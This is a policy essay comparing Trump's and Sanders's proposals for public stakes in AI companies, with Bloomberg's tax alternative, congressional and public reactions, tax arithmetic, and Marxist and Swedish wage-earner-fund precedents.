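Anthropic appears not to have been part of the talks. NOTUS reported this in early June, as summarized in Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026). Anthropic's spokespeople declined to comment to NOTUS, but a person familiar with the company's dealings told the Washington Examiner the same thing a few days later. After the OpenAI offer became public, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had still not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). If these sources are right, Trump had not spoken about shares with "all of them".

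Anthropic told Reuters that it was exploring a "digital dividend", payments to Americans that the government would fund by taxing the AI industry. The government would not own any part of the companies under that plan.

Google declined to comment to NOTUS and did not answer Reuters. Elon Musk's AI company xAI declined to comment to the Examiner, and his rocket company SpaceX declined to comment to NOTUS. None of the three outlets listed Microsoft among the companies it had asked. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome because its percentage stake in OpenAI would fall slightly if OpenAI issued new shares to a public fund.

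This silence is not evidence of consent. NOTUS points out that AI companies depend on the federal government for regulatory and practical support, so they have reason to avoid a public quarrel with the president. Executives who disliked the idea might also have expected it to fade. One unnamed person in the industry did tell the Examiner that "we don't endorse the business model".

Matching OpenAI's terms would also be harder for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell AI, so 5% of either company is roughly 5% of an AI business. Google's parent, Alphabet, would also give away part of its advertising business. If the government instead accepted shares in the AI work alone, Alphabet would have to separate that work from the rest of the company, a problem the Sanders bill tries to solve by compulsion.

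### What would need Congress

In a June article carried by The Financial Express, Reuters described three routes that policymakers, companies and advocates had proposed: government representatives on company boards, targeted taxes, and federal funding in exchange for equity. The voluntary donation that OpenAI reportedly offered is a fourth. The president could do far more alone under some of these routes than under others.

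**Donated shares** need the least from Congress at the start. The Treasury and Commerce departments already have some authority to accept gifts that help with their work, and the administration could argue that this covers shares. But the Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury unless Congress has approved them by law, so the president could not send dividends from government-owned shares straight to citizens on his own authority. A 1945 law also bars federal agencies from setting up a corporation to act for the government unless Congress specifically permits it, which would limit how the administration could build a new fund.

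Companies would also have a legal problem, because directors who give away 5% of a business for nothing must be able to show shareholders that the company benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic could defend such a gift more easily than most, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That defense would be weaker if the directors had acted mainly to please the White House.

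One option is to exchange federal funding for equity, as the administration did with Intel. Axios notes that the administration has often taken shares in return for federal money that was originally meant to come without ownership conditions. It could do that with Intel because Congress had already approved grants for chipmakers, but AI developers have no comparable pool of grants. OpenAI has discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories, but Altman said in November 2025 that it had not sought them for its data centers.

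The companies need money. Reuters reported in June that Alphabet was increasing its share sales to $84.75 billion, and the government could in principle be one of the buyers. But 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation would cost more than the $39 billion that Congress set aside in 2022 for grants to build U.S. chip factories. The administration would almost certainly have to ask Congress for new money on that scale.

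Only Congress can impose a tax, so an executive order could not create either Sanders's tax, which companies would pay in shares, or Anthropic's digital dividend, which they would pay in cash. A cash tax would avoid most of the problems of ownership, because the government would have no shares to vote or protect.

**Board representatives.** The president may not need Congress if a company agrees to put a government nominee on its board, but forcing one on an unwilling company would take a law. Congress did something similar in 1962, when it set up the satellite company Comsat and let the president appoint three of the fifteen directors, while shareholders elected the rest. A 5% stake would not bring a seat by itself, since a holder of that size can rarely elect a director without help from others.

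The president therefore has a fairly clear path to acquiring small stakes if companies agree. It would be much harder for him to pay citizens from those stakes, as he promised in June.

It is uncertain how freely companies would agree. The administration can create difficulties for an AI developer without new legislation, as it did in June by ordering export controls on Anthropic's models. A government lawyer warned Intel against "thinking that this is a negotiation", according to board papers from a shareholder lawsuit quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026). No similar evidence has appeared about OpenAI, whose chief executive raised the idea himself.

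### The Nvidia idea and the position in December

The talks about AI developers seem to have produced no agreement in the five months after the OpenAI report. During that time the administration continued to buy into other businesses. By December 1 it owned stakes in 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Stoll's *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* described an earlier group of seven planned deals, all in the AI supply chain. The group included the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and several much smaller companies, but no major developer of AI models.

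A government stake in Nvidia would be a far larger step. Trump raised the possibility in a New York Post interview on November 24, saying "I thought about it" and adding that he hadn't brought it up with the company but that it was "probably not too late" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). On December 1, the news site Semafor reported that senior White House officials said his interest should be taken seriously. He had still not raised the idea with Nvidia, and *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the administration had disclosed no size, price or timeline.

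Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had earlier ruled out a federal stake in Nvidia. Fox Business' *Bessent says Trump exploring stakes in 'other industries' after Intel deal* reported in 2025 that he expected further deals but not one with Nvidia. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) also reports that he opposed the idea.

The Intel deal would be hard to repeat at Nvidia. Intel was struggling and had grants that the administration could turn into an investment, whereas Nvidia is extremely profitable and has no obvious need for federal money. Nvidia is also far larger. At its peak value, about a fifth of America's annual economic output, a 5% stake would be worth roughly $300 billion, about seven times as much as the same share of OpenAI. The government would have to find that money or persuade Nvidia's shareholders to accept something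 else in exchange.

Primack also writes that Trump has leverage over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and has already shown that he can bully the company's board. He expects a deal to attract scrutiny in Congress, where members of both parties were frustrated with Huang and the White House. On the day of the Semafor report, House members accused Huang of giving evasive answers in closed-door testimony.

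## How far the two agree, and Bloomberg's alternative

Trump and Sanders both want the public to own part of the AI industry so that it shares in the gains, and they partly agree that the government should hold stock in the companies. Judging from what Trump has said, they are far apart on whether the public should control them. People who say the two have converged could mean agreement on any of these three points.

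### Comparing the two plans

| | Sanders | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% | Not stated |
| Company's consent | Not needed | Needed, so far |
| Legal basis | A tax that Congress would pass | None named |
| Votes | Yes, with board seats | Not mentioned |
| Payout | About $1,000 a person each year | "We'll see" |
| Stated purpose | Shared wealth and a public say over AI | Making AI popular and staying ahead of China |

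**Premise.** Sanders rests the public's claim on the collective knowledge behind AI, and Trump also wants Americans to share in the industry's success. Vice President JD Vance has made the administration's case more fully. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that he said Trump supported giving Americans a stake, with a preference for "pre-distribution" over cash. That means giving people assets that earn money instead of later taxing the owners and distributing the proceeds. Vance also told the podcast host Joe Rogan that if AI's new wealth all went to one segment of people, "you're going to have communism". *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) quotes this remark to argue against him.

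Sanders and Trump have different reasons for public ownership, which explains why only Trump's idea needs the companies' consent. Sanders thinks the companies owe the public for what they used, so they wouldn't get to choose whether to pay. Trump talked about pieces that "could be given" to the public so that people would like AI better, and the companies would have to be willing to give them.

Trump and Sanders would both use shares, but Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the equity for children's Trump accounts, according to Semafor's reporting as relayed by Munis (2026) in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. Lutnick's version, like Sanders's, would make the government a shareholder, while under Bessent's, children might own the shares instead.

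Sanders wants public ownership to carry enough votes to stop companies from doing harm. Trump has not mentioned votes in AI companies, and his administration agreed to vote its Intel shares as management directs. He sometimes wants control, as with the golden share in U.S. Steel, but he has not publicly proposed a golden share in an AI developer. Axios notes that even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow, which fits Trump's light regulation of them. The directors in Sanders's plan could vote to slow those companies down.

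### What they have said about each other

On Air Force One, a reporter asked Trump whether it was odd to agree with Sanders. Trump said no and, according to the transcript that Senate Democrats published, added that many of Sanders's supporters had voted for him after Sanders lost the Democratic primaries, because on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart". He did not endorse the 50% figure or discuss the plan.

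Axios took Trump's remark to be about Sanders himself, whereas Cappelletti and Kim thought it was about the economic views of the two men's voters. His "we" could support either reading. In both, he was talking about economics in general and why he had won votes, so the remark is weak evidence that he and Sanders agree about AI companies.

Sanders was asked about Trump's version three days later at the National Press Club. He said Trump had sharp political instincts and understood people's fear that AI would take their jobs and enrich a few executives. But he also said, "Do I have great confidence that Trump will do the right thing? No," according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site. When he introduced his bill on June 18, he told reporters he had not spoken to the White House about it.

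Sanders's meeting with Sam Altman on June 3 shows how important control is in negotiating a public stake. Altman wanted to work with him to promote public equity in general, according to people with knowledge of the conversation, but would not accept 50%. Sanders's team said the figure was meant to give the public decision-making power, so a smaller stake would have removed one of the two things Sanders wanted. Sanders also objected to the AI industry's election spending. Altman afterward called the conversation "great" and added that the two "obviously don't agree on everything".

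Sanders was less warm two weeks later, telling reporters that it was hard to talk to AI companies "because they have a gun at our heads", meaning the money they could spend to defeat candidates who favored regulation. Munis reports that Sanders called Altman a "good politician", as he had previously called Trump.

### One plan or two?

Some observers saw a convergence before Trump had said anything about AI companies. On June 3, Chalfant (2026) wrote in Semafor, in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*, that the "political horseshoe" was bending, a reference to the idea that the far left and far right end up close together. She described Sanders's plan as closely related to Trump's stakes in Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials. Trump had already taken those stakes, so the comparison doesn't depend on how anyone interprets his remarks two days later.

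The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, goes further in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026). It acknowledges that Trump has not specified the details and that his justifications differ from Sanders's, but argues that where his plan is heading increasingly resembles Sanders's vision. It reasons mainly that a government that shares in a company's profits "inevitably" comes to share in directing it. If that is true, the difference over votes hardly matters, because even a 5% stake would lead to control.

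The word "inevitably" is too strong. The federal government already takes a share of many companies' profits through the corporate income tax without choosing their products. Owning shares in a few named companies may well tempt officials to interfere more than a general tax does, but that would depend on how officials behave, not on profit-sharing alone.

Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, describes the proposals as "very different things" despite some overlap. She quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, who sees progressives and the administration converging from different starting points on the intuition that AI's wealth can't go only to a few private owners. There is good evidence that they are converging on this premise. Nolan also reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist,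 wants to force AI companies to hand over half their equity. His position is much closer to Sanders's than to Trump's, both in the size of the stake and in making companies give it up.

Axios stresses the difference, describing Trump as a profit-seeking dealmaker rather than a populist. So does Harold Meyerson, editor at large of *The American Prospect* and a democratic socialist, who attributes Trump's interest to a need to magnify himself. Meyerson writes that Sanders and his allies are concerned with the distribution of income and with oversight of a technology that may change too fast for ordinary regulation, and that Trump has not raised the second concern. Meyerson supports public ownership, so he has reason to distance it from Trump's version, just as CEI has reason to group the two men together because it opposes both. But he is right that Trump has not raised oversight in his remarks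 on shares.

### Did each party spare its own side?

Bloomberg writes that Democrats and Republicans "have offered little criticism of their party comrades", but several had objected by July 20. Republican officeholders, though, mostly avoided criticizing Trump by name.

David Sacks posted his objection on June 5, hours before Trump spoke. The "stupidity" in his phrase "stupidity tax" was that of AI executives, although in headlines the phrase looks like an insult to Sanders. Sacks thought Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had frightened the public by predicting massive job losses, and he wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal" as a penalty for their mistake. He did not support it because he thought nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government that was already under way. According to Ma, he warned that a government AI could rewrite history, enforce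 ideological conformity and watch Americans on a huge scale, and he expected conservatives to be among its targets.

Sacks gave his warning about "direct ownership and control" before Trump made his remarks, so he could not have been answering them. But the warning applied to any government, and NOTUS had reported the administration's talks with AI companies the day before. Axios attributes his position mostly to his libertarian leanings and his worry about what Democrats might do with the shares once they returned to power.

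Semafor then asked senators about government stakes after Trump's remarks. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes two Republicans:

- Mike Rounds of South Dakota feared that the government would tie itself to one or two companies and then find that another had a better product. "I don't necessarily care for the idea," he said.
- Josh Hawley of Missouri did not want "big government owning Big Tech" and would rather break up the big companies. He was warmer toward a sovereign wealth fund.

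Rounds's objection is stronger against picking individual companies, as the administration has done so far, than against a rule that covers every large developer. Hawley's distinction is harder to follow, since a sovereign wealth fund that held AI shares would be a form of government ownership. He may have meant a fund that held small stakes in a wide range of companies and did not interfere in how they were run.

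A third Republican, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, had told Semafor before Trump's remarks that he didn't want the government involved in the private sector. He was responding to Sanders's proposal, but his principle would also rule out Trump's stakes.

Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said the proposal sounded "communist", a blunter criticism than any of these Republicans made of Trump. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, was open to discussing government stakes but worried that competitors would expect the government to favor its own companies when awarding contracts. Angus King of Maine, another independent who sits with the Democrats, saw a "built-in conflict of interest" for a government that regulates companies it partly owns. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, liked the idea.

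Outside Congress, Ben Ritz of the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, attacked Sanders in a letter to the New York Times. He argues in *Liberals Must Oppose Nationalizing AI* (Ritz, 2026) that Sanders's claim about collective knowledge could justify taking part ownership of almost any business, since nearly all use public research or infrastructure. He also asks why the left would offer control of important companies to Trump, whose government he calls proto-authoritarian.

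Conservative writers criticized Trump by name more readily than Republican senators did. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board wrote that he had "helped pave Mr. Sanders's road to AI socialism", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI makes strange bedfellows* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* mainly attacks Sanders but adds that Trump has done a lot to normalize government ownership.

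Bloomberg's claim therefore fits elected Republicans fairly well, Democrats less well, and conservative commentators badly. His complaint about Republicans was still being made in October, when DeHaven (2026) wrote in *Donald J. Trump* that they were "there for him" as Trump took over the means of production.

### Democrats and the existing stakes

Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and some now want to use Trump's methods for their own purposes. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026), published by Semafor in October, reported that progressives were already considering how to use stakes in private companies to achieve their goals, looking ahead to the 2028 election.

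These plans mostly concern energy and other strategic industries rather than AI developers. In *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, Harder (2026) quotes Jennifer Granholm, energy secretary under President Biden, who ruled out "state ownership of enterprises" but said the government might take "a little bit of an ownership slice" for national security or to compete with other countries. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was also open to federal stakes but objected to the administration's lack of transparency.

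Representative Sean Casten of Illinois disagreed. He wants a more active industrial policy but called buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous", partly because he doesn't see how a future president could sell the Intel shares without collapsing the price. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, which tracks the government's deals, suggested a federal chief investment officer to oversee the holdings and their eventual sale.

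If Granholm's view prevails, the two parties could come to agree that the government should take small stakes in companies that need long-term money, in return for helping them. Neither Trump nor Sanders has proposed this for AI. It resembles the Intel deal much more than Sanders's bill.

### What the public wants

The June survey that found strong support for Sanders's idea included an experiment. Verasight, a polling company, asked 1,690 adults about requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and randomly chose whether to mention that the proposal was Sanders's. Verasight reported the results in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

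| | Sanders not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

Even with Sanders's name attached, nearly half of Republicans supported a proposal far more radical than anything Trump has suggested. Support among all adults was five points lower in the version with his name, but that may be chance, since only about half the sample saw each version. The drop was larger among Republicans, though it is based on fewer people.

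Respondents could not choose a smaller stake or a cash tax instead of this plan. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big* (2026) cautions that redistribution usually polls better in the abstract than in its details. Two surveys from August 2025, just after the Intel deal, show how much wording can matter. The Washington Times (2025) reported one in which 62% agreed that the government should have a stake in national security companies that receive taxpayer support. The other survey's question did not mention taxpayer support, and Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company, while 56% disapproved.

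A separate Verasight survey in early June is more encouraging for Bloomberg. In it, 1,000 adults could choose any of seven responses to AI. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (Verasight, 2026) reports that the most popular, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centers and pay everyone a dividend. Only 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. Public ownership was not among the choices, so the survey cannot show whether people prefer a tax to a stake.

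### Using AI and buying shares

Bloomberg's alternative to public ownership relies on the use of AI, wider share ownership and taxes.

People gain from using AI when it is worth more to them than it costs. Someone who gets useful medical or legal information from a free chatbot benefits even if she has no savings, so the benefits of use may reach more people than profits do. But these benefits don't replace a lost salary. Sanders and Schneier add that money flows from the people and small businesses that use AI to the owners of AI companies.

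More than 60% of Americans owned stock in 2025, up from less than 7% in 1960, according to The American Spectator's *The Government Should Not Own the Means of Production in America*. That figure counts all stockholders equally, whether they have $500 in a retirement account or $500 million.

The amounts are far less even. According to Federal Reserve estimates for 2025, the richest tenth of households owned nearly nine-tenths of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half owned about 1%. These estimates leave out much of the money in workplace pensions, which is spread somewhat more evenly. If a company paid American households $100 in dividends in those proportions, the poorer half would receive about $1, compared with about $50 if a public fund divided the same $100 equally among everyone.

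A listing also comes late. Ordinary investors can then buy shares, but the price already includes much of the expected profit. The largest gains go to people who held shares earlier. Fortune reported that Anthropic's listing was set to make its average employee worth more than $40 million. Meyerson writes that the June listing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire. New shareholders can still do well if the companies outperform expectations, but they have to pay for their shares and can lose their money.

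Huddleston and DeHaven, both of the Cato Institute, also recommend wider private ownership as the answer to Vance's worry about concentrated wealth. They want Congress to reject federal stakes, but they don't explain how people without savings would get more shares. The Trump accounts are one possible way, and companies could give shares to those accounts without the government keeping any.

### Fixing the tax code

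Bloomberg expects AI to raise tax revenue by growing the economy. Meyerson doubts that growth alone will help most people. He writes that pay has risen far more slowly than productivity since the 1970s, although economists dispute the size of the gap. Growth might not raise tax revenue either. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes provided more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate income tax less than a tenth. Revenue would grow if AI created jobs, as Bloomberg expects, but the government could collect less from a larger economy if AI moved income from wages to company profits.

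Bloomberg doesn't say how Congress should fix the tax code if AI companies pay too little. The federal corporate tax is 21% of taxable profit, so a company that loses money generally owes none. Lichtenberg reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, with revenue running at nearly $47 billion a year.

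Companies can also use losses to offset up to 80% of their taxable profit in future years. If OpenAI had $44 billion of losses for tax purposes, it could eventually save about $9 billion in tax. Congress made deductions more generous in 2025 by letting companies write off the cost of domestic research and much of their equipment immediately. Profitable companies can benefit too. Tesla was one of 114 companies that paid no current federal income tax, according to a 2026 Fortune headline.

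Sanders saw this difficulty and wrote that his tax would fall on AI companies' stock, which he called "far more valuable" than their profits. In an example from Axios, a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. The company would need about $286 billion of taxable profit to owe that much corporate tax in a year.

The comparison makes a stake look better than it is. Investors value the company at $3 trillion because they expect large profits later, and the government would tax those profits too. Suppose the company eventually earns $100 of taxable profit, pays the full 21% and gives the rest to its shareholders:

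| | Tax | Public stake's share | Total for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | $21 | $0 | $21 |
| 5% stake | $21 | $3.95 | $24.95 |
| 50% stake | $21 | $39.50 | $60.50 |

In this example, a 5% stake brings in about as much as raising the company's tax rate from 21% to 25%. The 28% corporate rate Bloomberg proposed when he ran for president in 2020 would raise more. So he is right that the government doesn't need shares to collect what OpenAI reportedly offered. But to match the 50% stake Sanders proposes, Congress would need a rate of about 60%, and nothing in Bloomberg's column suggests he would support that.

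A tax on profits and a government stake would still work differently while profits are small and valuations are large. The government could sell shares before the companies made a profit, but the tax would raise nothing until they did. If the profits never came, the shares would lose most of their value, so the government would raise much from them only if it had sold in time. Companies can also use deductions to reduce their taxable profit without making their shareholders poorer, because dividends and gains on shares don't depend on what the tax code counts as profit.

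The tax code also lets owners defer or avoid income tax on their gains. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes no income tax on the increase until he sells. He can borrow against the shares in the meantime, and if he keeps them until he dies, his heirs never owe income tax on that gain. A higher corporate rate would not change this. If Bloomberg wants to tax the wealth that AI is creating now, he would need to propose taxing large gains before sale or at death, and his column proposes neither.

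Some on the left would still choose taxes over a fund. Dean Baker, for example, called for higher corporate taxes, stricter antitrust enforcement and shorter working weeks, according to Common Dreams. A tax on every company's profits would also make the government's revenue depend on the whole economy, so officials would have little financial reason to favor one AI developer over another.

A tax would not give the public votes in AI companies. That would matter little to Trump, who hasn't asked for votes and could pay Americans from tax revenue if Congress agreed. Sanders also wants the public to be able to block harmful projects, so a tax would leave out half his plan. Someone who shared that goal but accepted Bloomberg's objections to ownership would have to turn to regulation, which Bloomberg's column does not propose.

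## Whether either plan is what Marx had in mind

Bloomberg writes that Karl Marx is smiling and would "love it", but he never explains why. The argument he leaves out probably runs like this:

1. Marx wanted the state to own the means of production, which are the machines, buildings and materials that people use to make things.
2. AI companies are means of production.
3. A government stake in an AI company is state ownership.
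4. Marx would therefore approve of government stakes in AI companies.

Each of the first three statements is partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Marx cared which class ran the state, and neither Sanders nor Trump proposes to change that.

### What Marx and Engels wrote

In *The Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Friedrich Engels (1848) called for workers to win political power, gradually take capital from its owners, and centralize all the instruments of production in the hands of the state, which they defined as the working class organized as the ruling class. The first measures they proposed included a national bank with a monopoly on credit, state control of transport and communication, and more state-owned factories.

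This gives Bloomberg some support. Huddleston and DeHaven similarly call government ownership the "central economic prescription" of communism. It also doesn't matter much that a stake is only partial, because Marx and Engels expected to proceed in steps.

But they had no such hopes for the governments of their own day, which they thought served the owners of capital. In an 1872 preface to the *Manifesto*, they added that workers could not simply take over the existing state machinery and use it for their own purposes.

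In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), Engels argued that when an ordinary government takes over an industry, it becomes "the national capitalist", and the workers still work for wages. He thought state ownership could help prepare the way for socialism but was not itself socialism.

Engels also mocked people who called every state takeover socialist, saying that by their standard the army's regimental tailor was socialist too. Otto von Bismarck, Germany's conservative chancellor, had bought up the main Prussian railways, and Engels thought he did it to have them ready for war, turn railway workers into obedient voters, and gain an income that parliament did not control.

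Marx would also have objected to judging a plan by the checks it sends out. In his *Critique of the Gotha Program*, written in 1875, he called it a mistake to put the main stress on how a society distributes income, because distribution depends on who owns the means of production.

### Machines and shares

Chips, data centers and trained models are means of production in the ordinary sense, since businesses use them for work such as writing software and drafting contracts. The Sanders bill would cover more of them than a stake in OpenAI would, because it includes chipmakers and data centers, while OpenAI rents much of its computing power from other companies.

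Owning shares is less direct than owning machines, because the company owns the machines and its directors decide how to use them. If a government holds 5% of a company and gives up its votes, it gets a little of the income from the machines and almost no say over them.

Marx noticed this separation. In the third volume of *Capital*, which Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, he described companies whose managers ran them with other people's money. He considered these companies a transitional form between capitalism and what would follow it. By that reasoning, Marx could also have approved of the stock market listings that Bloomberg recommends.

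### Who owns, who controls and who gets the income

People use "socialism" for several arrangements that share little except some form of public or collective ownership. They often confuse these arrangements with state capitalism, an economy of profit-seeking firms in which the state is a major owner or directs investment.

| | Who owns the companies | Who controls them | Who gets the income |
|---|---|---|---|
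| Full nationalization | The state | Officials, or managers they appoint | The treasury |
| State capitalism | The state, often with private investors | Managers, under pressure from the state | The state and private investors |
| Market socialism | Workers or the public | Workers or the public's representatives | Workers or the public |
| Passive sovereign wealth fund | Mostly private investors | Managers and private investors | All shareholders, including the fund |

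Under market socialism, companies still compete for customers. Communist Yugoslavia came closest to this system. Officially, neither private investors nor the state controlled its firms, but formal ownership can be a poor guide to control. Westerberg (2022) points out in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* that, in practice, the Communist Party decided who could be elected to run the firms.

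### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway, but the closest precedent for his transfer of new shares comes from Sweden. In August 1975, Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main trade union confederation, LO, proposed with two colleagues that companies issue new shares every year to funds that trade unions would control.

The plan grew out of a problem with LO's wage policy. LO bargained for equal pay for equal work, whatever each employer could afford. If one carmaker could pay $30 an hour and another only $20, and the union settled for $20 at both, the richer company kept $10 an hour that its workers might have won. Meidner (1978), in *Employee Investment Funds*, called such gains "excess profits". He wanted the funds to offset them, slow the concentration of wealth, and give employees more influence over the economy.

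According to Westerberg, companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would have issued the funds shares worth 10% to 20% of their annual profits. The money would have stayed in the business while its ownership gradually changed. A company that earned 10% of its value each year and owed the funds a fifth of that would issue new shares worth 2% of its value annually, and the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. They would have reached half ownership of more profitable companies sooner. OnLabor, a blog about labor law, cites a projection that Volvo's employees would have had working control in five years and a majority within twenty.

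The economist Meidner wanted to end private control of big business and cited Marx, saying that "we cannot change society without also changing ownership." But he rejected nationalization, which he associated with "bureaucratic state capitalism", and gave the shares to unions instead.

LO's congress adopted the plan unanimously in 1976 and sang the *Internationale*, the socialist anthem. The leaders of the Social Democratic Party, LO's political ally, were much less keen. By 1978, a joint version covered only companies with more than 500 employees. Employers saw the funds as a threat to their existence and fought them with the labor movement's methods, including mass rallies. At least 80,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm in October 1983.

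Parliament passed a far weaker version later that year. Five regional funds would buy existing shares on the stock market with money from taxes on profits and payrolls. Each fund had to stay below 8% of the votes in any listed company, and the funds would receive no new money after 1990. They never held more than about 7% of the Swedish stock market, according to OnLabor.

Researchers agree that this version gave workers little power, but they disagree about its returns. *Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) found that the funds generally met their financial targets. Westerberg, who used the funds' own archives, found that they fell slightly short, and he attributes this to inexperienced boards, limited investment opportunities and hostility from business. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Pontusson and Kuruvilla's figures stopped in 1989 and Swedish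 shares lost about 30% of their value the next year.

A center-right government abolished the funds after winning the 1991 election. Their assets went partly to research foundations and partly to two venture capital companies, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *What pushed Sweden away from socialism?* One of those companies, Bure, became an important backer of private businesses entering Sweden's welfare services.

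Marxists still disagree about Sweden's wage-earner funds. Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) presents the original plan as a blueprint for a socialist transition today. The Spanish economist del Rosal, in *Los fondos de inversión de los asalariados en Suecia* (2025), concludes that the funds Sweden actually created helped capitalism work better and never threatened private ownership. A scholar who applied that standard to OpenAI's reported offer of 5% would find little Marxist about it.

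### Where Sanders fits

The Sanders bill resembles Meidner's plan in how it obtains the shares, but not in who would vote them.

| | Meidner's plan, 1976 | Swedish law, 1983 | The Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the shares | New shares each year, based on profits | Bought on the stock market | New shares equal to all existing ones |
| Limit on ownership | None | Under 8% of the votes for each fund | 50%, or 60% for a company that underpays |
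| Who votes | Unions | Fund boards and local unions | The Commission |
| Who gets the income | Employees as a group | The pension system | The public, as Congress decides |

The bill would act much faster than Meidner's plan. A company that made no profit would have owed Meidner's funds nothing, so OpenAI would have kept all its shares while it was losing money. Sanders's bill would take half of them immediately. In the long run, though, Meidner's plan was more radical. Ikebe's *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (2022) says the funds would eventually have gained majority ownership, and nothing in the plan stopped them there. The plan also applied to every industry.

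Workers would have less power under Sanders's bill than under Meidner's plan. Only one of the Commission's seven seats would go to a labor representative, and employees of AI companies would not elect anyone. Sanders's office says "workers, parents, teachers, artists, scientists, communities and the American people" must decide the future of AI, but under the bill they would do so only through the politicians who choose the Commission.

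Sanders once proposed something closer to Meidner's plan. When he ran for president in 2019, he wanted large companies to transfer at least 2% of their stock each year until workers owned 20%. Trustees elected by the workers would have managed the shares, according to The New Republic. Before he released the details, the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project (2019) welcomed the idea as "funds socialism", a tradition it traces through Meidner to the Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding in 1910. The new bill would take a much larger share but give the votes to federal appointees instead of workers' trustees. Judging by what they wrote about the state, Marx and Engels would have cared more about the loss of workers' votes than about the larger share.

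It is still fair to call the bill socialist. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist, and his bill would put half the shares of an industry's largest companies into public ownership, with directors who could put other goals ahead of profit. If the Commission won most of the seats on a company's board, the company would be nationalized in the sense that the Commission would control it. But private investors would keep half the shares and half the dividends, companies would still compete for customers, and other industries would stay in private hands. The bill would create something like market socialism in one industry.

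Some writers on the left want to go further than Sanders, whose plan is a compromise compared with theirs. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* starts, as he does, from the claim that AI companies took humanity's collective work, but argues that the public should own AI and that any bailout should mean nationalization. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. Someone could accept Ackerman's argument without being a socialist, since few people want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

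### Where Trump fits

Trump has attacked communism while buying into companies. In one week in the fall of 2025, his administration announced a 5% stake in the mining company Lithium Americas, and he wrote that "A Communist Mayor in NYC" would be the best thing that could happen to Republicans. He meant Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist then running for mayor. The Washington Examiner's *Trump ramps up private sector intervention even as he warns of socialism* quotes the political scientist John Pitney, who says Trump's supporters do not associate "socialist" with specific ideas and hear it as code for people they loathe.

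Trump's reasons for public stakes are close to the ones that Engels attributed to Bismarck. Engels said Bismarck took over railways to use them in war, secure the loyalty of railway workers and raise money. Trump wants to stay ahead of China, and he expects Americans to like AI better if they share in its success. He also wants money, and his press secretary called the administration's stakes and revenue deals a "creative solution" to the national debt. The comparison is imperfect because Bismarck took over whole railway lines and Trump has mostly taken minority stakes, but Engels would not have called Trump's deals socialist.

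State capitalism is a better name for them. *Republican Socialism*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the economics writer Greg Ip, who saw America moving toward "state capitalism with American characteristics", a play on the Chinese Communist Party's name for its own system. Reason strongly opposes Trump's stakes but agrees that they are not what Marx would have recommended, since they involve no workers' uprising and the state is not withering away. A small stake in AI developers could be milder still, and would be close to a passive sovereign wealth fund if the government gave up its votes and paid out the dividends.

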